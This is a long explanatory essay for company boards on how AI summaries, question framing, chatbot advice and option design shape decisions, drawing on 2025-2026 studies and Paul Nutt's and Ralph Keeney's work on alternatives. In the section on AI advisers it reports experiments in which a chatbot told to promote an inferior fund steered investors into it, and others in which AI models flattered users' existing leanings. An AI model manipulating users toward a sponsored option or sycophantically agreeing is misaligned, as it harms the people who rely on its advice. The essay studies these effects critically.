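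Alessa and colleagues did not compare the LLMs with human summarisers. When a peer reviewer raised this, they agreed that the study cannot show whether LLMs are better or worse, but replied that human summaries are not feasible at the scale on which companies use LLMs. That is a fair answer for a shopping site with millions of reviews. A board would still need the comparison, because its company secretary could write the summary instead, and people also bury risks in the packs they write.

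### Hotel summaries and repeated themes

Quan and Shen (2026) found in *Soft Deception by Design* that TripAdvisor's AI-generated hotel summaries were more positive than customer reviews. They compared the summaries for 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 reviews, scoring the language of each text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings and for those with few reviews, where travellers most need a warning.

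Some of this gap may come from the method. Suppose 85 guests praise a hotel and 15 complain. The 15 complaints pull down the average score of the reviews, but a paragraph reporting "mostly praise, with some complaints about noise" can score close to the maximum because most of its words are positive. An accurate summary could therefore look inflated. Quan and Shen also compared the summaries with the reviews rather than with summaries written by people, and did not test whether anyone chose a different hotel.

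The hotel summaries were more positive than the reviews, while the first four models in the San Diego study most often made product reviews sound less positive. The two studies therefore don't support a general rule that AI summaries are too positive.

Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries on Amazon give too much weight to fake reviews, because the systems look for common themes and fake reviews resemble one another. If they are right, a summary of a board pack could lose important facts in a similar way, without any change in tone. Management's case for a project may appear in the cover paper, the slides and four appendices, while one engineer's doubts about the schedule may appear only once. A system that favours common themes would keep management's case and drop the engineer's doubts. Nobody seems to have tested this on board papers, but it would be easy to do.

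### How the wording of a question reaches the answer

When a director questions an LLM directly, she frames the question herself. She could describe the same odds by writing "The expansion has a 20% chance of success. Should we go ahead?" or "The expansion has an 80% chance of not succeeding. Should we go ahead?"

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested pairs like this in 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims. Seven LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when the question mentioned success and "no" when it mentioned failure.

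A low rate of reversals is only partly reassuring, because a board could treat "uncertain" and "no" quite differently. The wording also affected the text around the answer. Three people rated 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced which reply. They rated the replies to loss wording as presenting the action as riskier and as pushing the reader harder toward a particular course, each by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Wording affected the models' own risk scores most when success was unlikely. The gap between the two wordings was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, and 0.11 when it was 80%.

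In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 LLMs choose between gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. Gain and loss framing barely affected reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems. It strongly affected conversational models, more than it affected the 360 people who made the same choices.

A board can't rule out framing effects just by picking a reasoning model. Framing hardly affected the choices of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model tested in both studies, in the gambles, but the model changed its answer 32.6% of the time in Zhang's scenarios. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A model can calculate which gamble pays more on average and get the same result every time, but no such calculation settles whether a 40% chance of success is good enough to change careers or buy a competitor.

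The two studies may have tested different things. A model is perfectly consistent under Ge and colleagues' formula if it picks opposite options in the gain and loss versions. That makes sense if the loss version turned winnings into losses, so that the better gamble became the worse one, but not if the researchers only reworded the same outcome, as in the disease problem.

Chandramouli and Gernand tested six LLMs without reasoning on four scenarios modelled on the disease problem, wording the same outcomes as either gains or losses. All six chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The researchers then let the models read short cards with more facts about each option, such as its cost and worst case. Without the cards, GPT-4.1 had chosen the safe option 100% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. With four cards, its rate under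 loss wording rose to 96%.

Even so, giving an LLM the full board paper may not remove the problem. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they could have pushed the models toward the safe option without making them any less sensitive to wording. The results also varied a great deal. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 60 points with no cards and 66 with four.

Emphasis in the question also affects LLM decisions, though perhaps less than the headline figure would imply. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote moral, medical and legal dilemmas to stress different values, time horizons or vivid details, and found that 28.6% of decisions flipped. But paraphrases that kept the same emphasis flipped about 18%. Vivid detail flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did, while stressing a value flipped roughly twice as many. Some of those rewrites arguably changed the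 facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a careful reader could reasonably respond differently to the two. The main tests also used small models, which are probably less stable than the ones directors use.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a still larger swing. Wang and Zhang gave 82 models a puzzle in which everyone votes for A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B die if too few others join them. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the text stated that A was safe, and in 68.8% when it stressed that everyone would survive if most people chose B. The rules were the same, but the swing is hard to call an error, because a voter's choice depends on what others will do, and a text that stresses joint survival is a reason to expect more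 people to choose B.

### Which fixes help

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of making summaries more faithful. One was to tell the model to be unbiased, leave nothing out and keep the sentiment. Another was to divide the document into thirds, summarise each third separately with its own length limit, and join the results. According to UC San Diego, some worked for particular models and tasks, but none worked for all of them, and a few made the models less reliable in other ways.

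Summarising in parts guarantees that the appendices get some space, but it also gives an unimportant third of the text as much room as an important one. It could also separate a savings figure on page 10 from the condition attached to it on page 240. For a board pack, dividing the text by agenda item would probably be better than dividing it by length. One of the other fixes made the model less likely to use words with negative sentiment. That would be dangerous in a boardroom, because in a paper about closing a plant those words may be the warning.

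For questions, Zhang and colleagues had more success putting the probabilities into a standard form, which cut the share of answers that changed with the wording from 34.2% to 6.7% in a test with three models and 32 scenarios. A director can do something similar by giving the chances of both success and failure in her question. Asking the model to be objective looks less promising, because Hwang and colleagues found that simple instructions of this kind made the models more sensitive to framing. The method that did help requires access to a model's internal workings, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

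Because results differ so much between models, Chandramouli and Gernand advise people to test the model and prompt they plan to use, with the question worded in more than one way. A company could also test summaries by having an LLM summarize old board packs that already contain a human-written summary. Someone would list the facts in each pack that mattered to the decision, such as a reservation, a cost range or a contract condition. A colleague who doesn't know which summary is which would then count how many of those facts appear in each. Twenty packs would be enough to reveal a large difference, and the test would provide the comparison with human writers that both the San Diego and hotel studies lack.

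## AI advisers that push an option or agree with the asker

Unlike a summary, an AI in conversation adapts each reply to what the director has just written. It can answer her objections one at a time and pick up which way she is leaning, so it can influence her choice in two ways. It can steer her by arguing for an option it chose itself or one that somebody told it to promote. It can also be sycophantic, agreeing with her and strengthening whatever preference she already has.

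Steering and sycophancy affect a divided board differently. Suppose half the manufacturer's directors want to close the northern plant, half want to keep it, and all of them consult the same AI the night before the meeting. If the AI steers toward closure, the directors who want to keep the plant become less sure, and the board looks more united than it was. If the AI is sycophantic, both halves become surer of their views and move further apart. But if every director already favours closure, nobody in the room could tell whether the AI had steered them or just agreed with them.

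### A chatbot told to sell the worse fund

Steering is hard to measure when a choice has no right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by using a choice in which one option was certain to pay more. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much to invest each time. They then picked one of two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

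Someone who contributes *x* units therefore keeps 0.91(*x* − 2) in A or 0.97(*x* − 6) in B, and the same index growth multiplies both. A is therefore better for contributions up to 66 units, and B is better from 67. With a contribution of 45, for example, A leaves 39.1 units and B leaves 37.8. In that case A dominates B, which means it pays more in every possible future. No attitude to risk could justify choosing B, even though the two fees look like a trade-off.

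Some investors chose alone. Others first chatted with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model. The researchers randomly assigned it to promote fund A or fund B, but didn't tell it what arguments to use. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so it could do the arithmetic. Another group chatted with a fellow participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund the researchers had assigned. In a smaller, exploratory group, the paid advisers were people who said they worked as financial advisers.

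| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% (no fund promoted) | 63.7% (no fund promoted) | – |
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Paid lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
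| Paid financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of right choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Most investors were right to begin with, which left less room for improvement than for harm. In net terms, the chatbot corrected about 65% of the choices that would have been wrong and spoiled about 46% of those that would have been right. People therefore resisted the bad advice more than the good, but they still followed it far too often.

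The gap between the two columns amounts to a pass-through of 53%, compared with 37% in the Korean pension experiment, where employees only read a recommended portfolio. Conversation plausibly gives a chatbot more influence than a written page, but the tasks differ too much to prove that it explains the higher pass-through.

### Whether people persuade less well

The chatbot moved choices further than the paid lay advisers did, whether it promoted the better fund or the worse one. Some of those advisers probably didn't understand the fees, since more than a third of the people who chose alone got the answer wrong. With both chatbot groups combined, the AI moved choices 6.4 points further than professional advisers did when promoting the better fund, which was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and 3.6 points further when promoting the worse one, which could easily be chance. These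 results don't settle whether the AI is more persuasive than professionals, partly because only 200 investors had a professional adviser. An investment bank advising a board on an acquisition also has weeks and a relationship to work with, while the advisers in this study had ten typed messages to a stranger.

The reasons for the AI's advantage are unclear. Investors sent about as many messages to people as to the chatbot, most often just one. Both kinds of adviser argued mainly from the fees, the AI in 91% of conversations and people in 81%. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate every transcript for persuasiveness, with the source of the advice hidden. AI advice averaged 6.2 out of 9 and human advice 4.7, and in the simplest analysis this difference accounted for most of the gap in success. GPT-5 mini had also written the AI's advice, so its ratings may be biased, but ratings by a model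 from another developer gave similar results.

The investors also had little reason to check the chatbot's claim with a calculator, because picking the wrong fund cost them less than nine pence at the index's average growth. A board about to spend £40 million would have someone do the calculation. The effect would therefore probably be smaller for questions that arithmetic can settle, but many of a board's questions can't be settled that way.

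In *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a University of Bayreuth press release about the experiment, Greubel warns that biased advice can discourage people who would otherwise have made excellent decisions. Of the investors who contributed 67 units or more, 88% chose correctly without advice, and about 48% did so after a chatbot promoted the worse fund. But fund B was the right choice for everyone in that group, and 72% of the smaller investors also chose it without advice, even though it was wrong for them. Many people probably just picked the lower percentage fee, as Greubel and colleagues suggest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI can overturn real expertise, because it is easier to talk people out of a rule of thumb that happens to give the right answer than out of something they understand.

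### What telling people about the interest did

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this knowledge to make the investors more sceptical. They detected no effect, but the estimate is imprecise, so the warning could have reduced the harm from bad advice by up to about nine points.

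According to the University of Bayreuth, Herweg concluded that transparency about the use of AI is not enough. That may be right, but the warning he tested didn't identify which fund earned the bonus, so a suspicious investor couldn't tell which fund to be more skeptical of. A warning such as "The bank earns more if you choose Fund B" would be much more useful. Even this might fail, because in another 2026 experiment, which Greubel and colleagues cite, Salvi and colleagues found that disclosing sponsorship did not significantly reduce how effectively a chatbot sold the sponsored products.

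Customer feedback wouldn't reliably expose the problem either, because people who had been steered into a mistake were still satisfied on the whole. Investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

A director who uses an AI tool supplied by management or a software company normally can't see its instructions. GPT-5 mini promoted the inferior fund when instructed to, despite any rules its developer has about steering users. Deliberate steering of a board is perhaps less likely than accidental steering, where the AI favours the closure because it has been given only management's case for it.

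### When the AI agrees with the person asking

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured how an AI's agreement affects people's choices. In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each received ten tasks from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and a fund, or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or chatted for about three minutes with GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o. Their opening message, which they could edit, told the AI their leaning.

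The AI was sycophantic. On average, 62% of its arguments supported the participant's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. Without AI, the final answers of those who leaned toward a higher answer were 1.03 standard deviations above those of participants who leaned toward a lower one. With AI, the gap was about 0.81, or a fifth smaller. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

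The most likely explanation is the other 38% of the arguments. Someone who already favours closing a plant has thought of reasons to close it, so another adds little, but a good reason to keep it open may be new to her. In the tasks with a right answer, people who had used the AI also made slightly smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations.

In another version, the researchers told the AI to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of its arguments that supported that leaning rose to 77%, and the gap between the two groups returned to roughly its size without AI. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the benefit of the conversation, but on average it didn't make people more extreme than if they had decided alone. Commercial models seem to be far less sycophantic than this version. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, all favoured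 the user's side, but less strongly than the specially instructed one.

Participants also became more certain of their choices after chatting, which Conlon and Schwardmann take as a sign that the AI was informative even where there was no right answer. But the more sycophantic version raised certainty more than the ordinary one and reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. If flattery alone can make people surer, a director's increased confidence after talking to an AI is weak evidence that her decision improved.

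Moving away from one's leaning isn't always an improvement. If a cautious saver and a bold one end up with more similar portfolios, the new portfolios may suit both of them less. In a yes-or-no task, someone who starts at "yes" can only move to "no", so even random wavering narrows the gap. When the researchers used participants' certainty about their choices in place of the choices themselves in the three yes-or-no tasks, the narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. Board votes are mostly yes or no, so the smaller figure is probably the fairer one for them.

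None of the participants had spent two years promoting the option they leaned toward, as a chief executive may have done with an acquisition. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where someone's identity or pride is involved. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In its experiments, with 2,405 people in total, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a personal conflict and repair it. However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiments compared the sycophantic AI with one that took the opposite approach, so they can't show whether people would have done better with no AI.

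Sycophancy could also change whom people ask. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with an AI over three weeks or used no AI. Their preference for advice from friends and family over AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with a sycophantic AI than with a neutral one. This effect is small and concerns personal matters. The equivalent for a director would be asking the chatbot about the closure instead of the colleague who would have objected.

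### Answers to managers with a flawed plan

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) used tasks closer to a board's but tested only the AI's answers. They gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 30 business scenarios ranging from daily operations to strategy. Some models challenged a manager's flawed instruction, while others tended to go along with it. Answers improved when a person first cleared up ambiguities in the request, such as which crisis a manager meant by "the economic crisis".

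No manager made a decision in this study, so it can't show how many would have followed the bad advice. We can't infer that from how sycophantic the answers were either, because the AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment agreed with people and still moved them the other way. The study does show that the choice of model matters when the person asking is wrong.

An AI may support a decision because the user asked it to. TechTarget, a technology trade publication, describes a deal where an advocate chose the evidence and the user asked the AI to justify the decision rather than evaluate it. A board that later sees the AI's response may mistake it for an independent assessment.

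A company can check its own tool with the method Conlon and Schwardmann used on the 54 models. Someone asks about the plant closure in two separate conversations, writing "I'm leaning toward closing it" in one and "I'm leaning toward keeping it" in the other, and counts the arguments on each side. If the balance shifts with the stated leaning, the AI is being sycophantic. This test won't detect steering, because an AI that always favours closure will do so both times. To detect steering, the tester could swap the names on two suppliers' bids, leave the prices and terms unchanged, and see whether the AI recommends the bid with the same terms as before or the one with the same name.

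### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

Most participants in these experiments on choices were members of the public. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives, which makes it unusually relevant to boards. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the executives saw a chart of the chip-maker Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. A randomly chosen half then consulted ChatGPT while the rest talked to their peers, and everyone could revise their forecast.

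Executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers instead became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that the AI relied on past trends, that executives gave it too much authority, and that it lacked the caution people feel when a price has risen steeply.

The finding about optimism draws on forecasts from nearly 300 people, but their accuracy was judged against the price of one share at the end of one month. Suppose the share stands at $100, the peer groups forecast $101 and the ChatGPT users forecast $106. If the price ends the month at $98, the peer groups were more accurate, and if it ends at $110, the ChatGPT users were. Recruiting more executives wouldn't help, because all their forecasts would be judged against the same price. Showing that ChatGPT makes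 executives worse forecasters would require forecasts for many shares over many months.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the control group discussed with peers, so apparently nobody reconsidered alone, as in the pension and pathology studies. The peer groups could also average their forecasts and disagree with each other, which executives talking privately to ChatGPT could not do. The result could therefore mean that peer discussion helps rather than that ChatGPT harms. It gives a board some reason not to replace discussion with private AI conversations, but it is weak evidence against having both.

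### Whether an AI can remove biases

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy, tested whether an AI can also push people away from mistakes. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US questions designed to trigger well-known biases. One group had no AI, a second could choose to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The table compares the first and third groups.

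| Bias | What the researchers varied | Effect without AI | Effect when people had to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Whether a club had already paid £300 or £30 for a worse meeting room | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Whether the more reliable route to the airport had worked last time | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Whether people saw 100 or 50,000 before estimating daily US births | About 24,000 births | About 2,000 births |
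| Decoy effect | Whether a magazine offered a pointless third subscription | 10 points | 30 points |

The AI reduced three biases and roughly tripled the fourth. The anchoring result is less impressive than it looks, because an LLM can supply the number of births. After seeing the low anchor, people without AI gave a median answer of about 600, while those who had to use it answered close to 9,000, near the true figure of 9,900. The AI users probably copied its answer, which is sensible but wouldn't help them estimate a closure cost that nobody has published.

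In the magazine question, one option was a print-only subscription that cost the same as the print and online bundle. The AI correctly identified the print-only offer as a decoy but still recommended the bundle it was meant to sell. Without the decoy, the AI tended to advise against the expensive bundle. If a preparer adds an obviously weak option to a list, a director's chatbot could unintentionally help the preparer in the same way, by recommending the option that the weak one makes look better.

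As in the fund experiment, people followed the AI's advice. This improved their choices when the AI argued for the sensible option and worsened them when its reasoning was bad. BIT also tested a version that withheld answers and asked participants questions to make them reflect. This version did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost, outcome or anchoring effects, though it made people more consistent across two versions of a moral dilemma. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from telling people what to choose, so a board would get that benefit only when the AI is right.

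Uneven dropout makes all of these figures less certain. The study was finished by 94% of participants without AI, 70% of those who had to use it and 65% of those with the reflective version. The people who stayed may have been more patient or fonder of AI. BIT found that some effects could shrink a great deal or even reverse under the worst assumptions about who left.

At the end, the researchers took the AI away from everyone and asked two new questions, one about gym memberships that included a decoy and one about a non-refundable ticket for a film with terrible reviews. The groups didn't differ significantly on either question, so neither the protection against sunk costs nor the extra weakness for decoys detectably lasted. Participants had spent only a few minutes with the AI and nobody had tried to teach them anything, so longer use might have a different result. But a director who has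 used an AI to think through sunk costs on one project shouldn't assume she will spot them unaided on the next.

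## What counts as a real alternative

A board can have three options and still have little to decide. If the paper on the northern plant offers closure in March, June or September, the directors can choose only the closing date. Four tests help separate real alternatives from options that only make the list longer.

An alternative has to be feasible, meaning the company has the money, the time and the legal right to carry it out. Preparers can misuse this test by ruling out options that nobody has checked. If a paper excludes leasing as "not practical", directors have nothing specific to question, as they would if it said "the deed forbids subletting".

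A real alternative also has to differ from the proposal in kind, not only in degree. A simple check is to ask what would make each option fail. All three closure dates fail if the southern plant can't absorb the extra work, so they are versions of one plan. Leasing out half the site may not depend on the southern plant. A large enough difference in degree can become a difference in kind. For example, a £50 million refit might bankrupt the company when a £5 million one wouldn't.

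The preparer should be able to name a competent person who would defend the alternative at the meeting. That person may still prefer the proposal, but must think a sensible board could choose the alternative.

Finally, the preparer should have worked out the alternative as fully as the favoured option. If the closure plan has a timetable, a costing and a manager in charge, while leasing has one paragraph, leasing will look riskier simply because nobody has planned it in the same detail. The two descriptions needn't be the same length, but the preparer should answer the same questions in both.

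### Hard cases

A request to "approve the purchase of a competitor for £300 million" seems to offer two options. Saying no is feasible and different in kind, and some directors may well defend it, but usually nobody has worked out what the company would do next. Once the preparer writes down how the company would otherwise use the money, more options tend to appear, such as buying a smaller firm or licensing the technology. Some decisions really do have only two options, and adding a third would be padding. For example, a company with a settlement offer that expires on Friday can accept it or go to trial.

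Paul Nutt, a management professor at Ohio State University, described a costly yes-or-no decision in *Surprising but true* (1999). During an energy crisis, an air-conditioning manufacturer accepted a licence to sell a solar heat pump. In return, it had to develop one of the pump's key parts, but it tried for eight years without finding a suitable material. The chief executive gave up only when energy became cheaper. Nobody had asked how else the firm could find a product to complement its air conditioners.

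Another common design is a memo with one sensible option between two unacceptable ones. For example, the options might be to close a plant tomorrow, close it over 18 months, or rebuild it for £200 million. The first and last may be feasible, but no competent manager would defend them, and they make the middle one look moderate. The preparer should replace them with the strongest cases for closing the plant sooner and for keeping it open. If there are no such cases, the preparer should say that they found only one workable plan, so that the directors know to ask how thoroughly they looked for others.

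"Do nothing" belongs in the package as the baseline option, but it passes the tests only if the preparer describes it honestly. An honest description of keeping the northern plant open includes the cost of a new roof if it needs one, and doesn't call the option a disaster just because the sponsor of the closure does. Doing nothing is also different from waiting to decide. Suppose closure gains £20 million if the plant's largest customer stays and loses £25 million if it leaves, and there is a 60% chance that it stays. Closing now is worth £2 million on average (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25). Spending £3 million to keep the plant running until the customer decides, then closing only if the customer stays, is worth £9 million on average (0.6 × 20 − 3). A paper that offers only "close" and "do nothing" would leave out this better option.

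### Options added to flatter another

The decoy effect is the tendency of a weak option to make a similar but better one more attractive.

| Machine | Price | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | £4.0 million | £900,000 |
| B | £3.0 million | £600,000 |
| C | £4.2 million | £800,000 |

Choosing between machines A and B takes some thought, because A saves more and B costs less. Machine C costs more than A and saves less, so A dominates it. B doesn't dominate C, because C saves more than B. Adding C therefore gives directors an option that A clearly beats and B doesn't. If five of ten directors choose A when only A and B are offered, and seven choose it when C is added, C has changed two directors' choices even though nobody wants it.

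An inferior option can still be informative. If C is a genuine bid from another supplier, the directors can learn something about market prices from it. It then belongs in a list of rejected bids, with the reason for rejecting it, where the directors are less likely to mistake it for a serious option.

Anyone can check for decoys by looking for a row in the options table that another row beats or equals in every column. Somebody should do this before the directors consult a chatbot, since the Behavioural Insights Team found a decoy effect about three times as large among people who had to use AI. The check won't detect the memo with two unacceptable extremes, because each extreme is usually best at something. Rebuilding the plant, for example, saves the most jobs.

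### Nutt's studies of real decisions

The best-known evidence that organisations consider too few options comes from Nutt's research. His 1999 article covers 356 decisions in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20% of them. Decisions with more than one option succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest.

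Other accounts give different figures. Chip Heath, co-author of a popular book on decisions, told McKinsey Quarterly that leadership teams consider exactly one alternative in 70% of important strategic decisions. The New York Times' *How to Make a Big Decision* (2018) cites a figure of 15% from Nutt's first study, of 78 decisions. In *The Conduct of Decision Making* (1986), Nutt gives 15% as the share of cases in which managers had a separate stage for developing new options. In another 30%, managers looked for ready-made solutions from vendors or consultants, and some compared several bids, so the 15% figure doesn't mean that the other 85% all had only one option.

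Nutt's definition of success matters even more, because it makes the 14-point gap mainly a difference in how often plans stayed in use. He counted a decision as successful if the organisation adopted it and kept it in use for two years. By this measure, a completed merger was a success even if it later lost money, and dropping a bad new computer system to keep the old one was a failure. Nutt did find that decisions in use tended to score higher on value, but those ratings came from people involved in the decisions.

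The sample also doesn't closely represent the decisions made in a boardroom. Executives suggested the cases, and Nutt kept only those whose participants agreed on what had happened. Most concerned matters such as products, equipment and internal systems, and only about 10% were reorganisations, a category that included mergers.

Even a perfect measure of success wouldn't show that adding options helps, because managers who look for several options probably differ in other ways. They may have more time or face less pressure from a powerful sponsor. Suppose extra options made no difference, and unhurried teams succeeded 80% of the time and hurried teams 50%. If unhurried teams made two-thirds of the decisions with several options but only a fifth of the others, the success rates would be 70% and 56%, the same rates Nutt found.

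His results suggest one such difference. Managers who began by setting an objective kept 70% of their decisions in use, compared with 56% for those who began with a ready-made idea. An objective leaves people free to look for several options, so Nutt's comparison can't separate the benefit of having options from the benefit of having a clear aim. *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (1993), his study of 168 decisions, likewise found that imposing a fully developed idea was common and seldom worked. This is a reason to distrust a proposal that arrives finished, but adding two more options afterwards might not fix it.

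A German study, *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions* (Gemunden and Hauschildt, 1985), is sometimes cited for a much larger effect. According to a summary by the blogger nishio, *Quantity of choices and quality of decision making*, the study examined 83 decisions by managers at a single company. Eight years later, the same managers rated the results. The odds of a rating of at least "satisfactory" were 7.7 times as high with three options as with two. Odds exaggerate differences between common outcomes, so this could mean a rise from 60% to 92% in the share of decisions rated at least "satisfactory".

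Heath told McKinsey Quarterly about a study that sounds like this one but compares two alternatives with one. He may not be counting the status quo, which would make three options two alternatives. Either way, the managers rated their own work from memory, and the harder decisions may have had fewer good options. To learn whether an extra option helps, researchers would need to randomly assign some teams facing similar decisions to develop one.

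### Deriving options from objectives

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst at Duke University, has a method for finding options that pass the tests. Keeney (2021) recommends that people define the decision, list everything they want it to achieve, and only then create alternatives. Normally, people start with the options they already have and ask which is best. He argues in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* that alternatives matter only as means to achieve values.

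For the plant, the directors might want to reduce fixed costs, keep the largest customer and avoid losing skilled staff. The preparer then takes each objective alone and asks how the company could achieve it if nothing else mattered. The company could lease out half the site to reduce fixed costs, run only the largest customer's line to keep that customer, or run a single shift to keep skilled staff. It could also combine these ideas by running the customer's line on one shift and leasing out the rest, a plan that nobody would reach by comparing closure dates.

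*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter because they help to achieve something else. "Keep skilled staff" may be only a means to reliable deliveries. It can still suggest options, but the board should judge those options by whether they make deliveries reliable, or it will reject a plan that does so in another way.

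People need help finding alternatives. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people facing important personal decisions identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and that the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. If every alternative is equally likely to be the best one, most people would miss it. In four further studies, using objectives as prompts increased the number and quality of the options people created.

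People also forget some of their objectives. Bond and colleagues asked MBA students to list what mattered to them in choosing a business school, then showed them a list of 28 objectives. On average, the 62 students with usable answers had written down 6.0 of the objectives they recognised as relevant and missed 7.6. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five. So many of the missed objectives ranked high that the result can't be explained just by people ticking things that barely matter when given a longer list.

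A similar exercise at Seagate, a maker of disc drives, is closer to board work. Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of its new software company. Together they named 39 objectives, but on average each named only 36% of them. That share somewhat exaggerates how much each executive forgot, because the combined list grows with every person interviewed. Still, the executives agreed that the full list described the company's aims. A chair could easily copy the exercise by asking each director to write down their objectives before anyone drafts the options. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that forgotten objectives lead to worse decisions.

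### Why a long menu can be worse

A longer list may include good options that people would otherwise miss, but it leaves less time to analyze each one. A team with a fixed amount of time can study ten options only superficially. Bond and colleagues also cite research showing that people with more than a few alternatives tend to look closely at only some of them.

In a simple model of the cost, the true values of the possible options vary around their average with a standard deviation of £10 million. The preparer's estimates have a typical error of £10 million when there are two options to analyse, and the error grows as the preparer divides the same time among more options. The board picks the option with the highest estimate.

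| Options analysed | Typical error per option | How far above average the chosen option looks | How far above average it really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £10.0 million | £8.0 million | £4.0 million |
| 3 | £12.2 million | £13.4 million | £5.4 million |
| 5 | £15.8 million | £21.8 million | £6.2 million |
| 10 | £22.4 million | £37.7 million | £6.3 million |

Going from two options to three adds £1.4 million, while going from five to ten adds almost nothing. When the board compares more options, more of the winner's apparent advantage also comes from errors in its favour, so the board will be more disappointed with the result. The exact numbers depend on assumptions such as normally distributed values and independent errors, but the model gives a reason to generate many ideas and analyse only a few in depth.

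Considering several options doesn't have to slow a decision overall. Heath told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) that a single option slows people down, because they waver over it or can't bear to give it up. He cited Kathleen Eisenhardt's finding that the fastest teams in Silicon Valley considered a lot of information, though more information isn't the same as more options.

### When an AI supplies the options

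An LLM can write ten options in seconds, so a long list is no longer evidence that anyone searched for alternatives. The list is useful only if the options differ in kind. In the model above, suppose an LLM produces ten close variants whose true values vary by only £2 million. Even if the team could analyse each as carefully as if there were two, the board would gain about £0.6 million by picking the best-looking one, compared with £4 million from choosing between two options that really differ.

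Choi and colleagues got varied portfolios from GPT-4o, but these all drew on the same list of products and could differ only in the proportions, so the result doesn't show whether LLM options differ in kind. A company can check its own tool by asking for plans several times and counting how many would fail for different reasons, ignoring differences in wording. The prompt also affects which options the LLM produces. Asking "How should we close the northern plant?" will produce ways of closing it, whereas giving the LLM one objective at a time, as in Keeney's method, at least leaves room for other options.

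Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether AI-written alternatives help business people judge an AI's work. They first asked ten professionals in marketing, sales or business development to find flaws in eight analyses of a television maker's sales data by Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. The participants saw plain-English explanations but no code. Although they knew that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers could earn a bonus, they didn't detect any flaw consistently. They noticed wrong statements more often than missing elements, and nobody pointed out the variables that the AI should have added to its sales forecast. Directors reading a list of options have the same difficulty noticing that one is missing.

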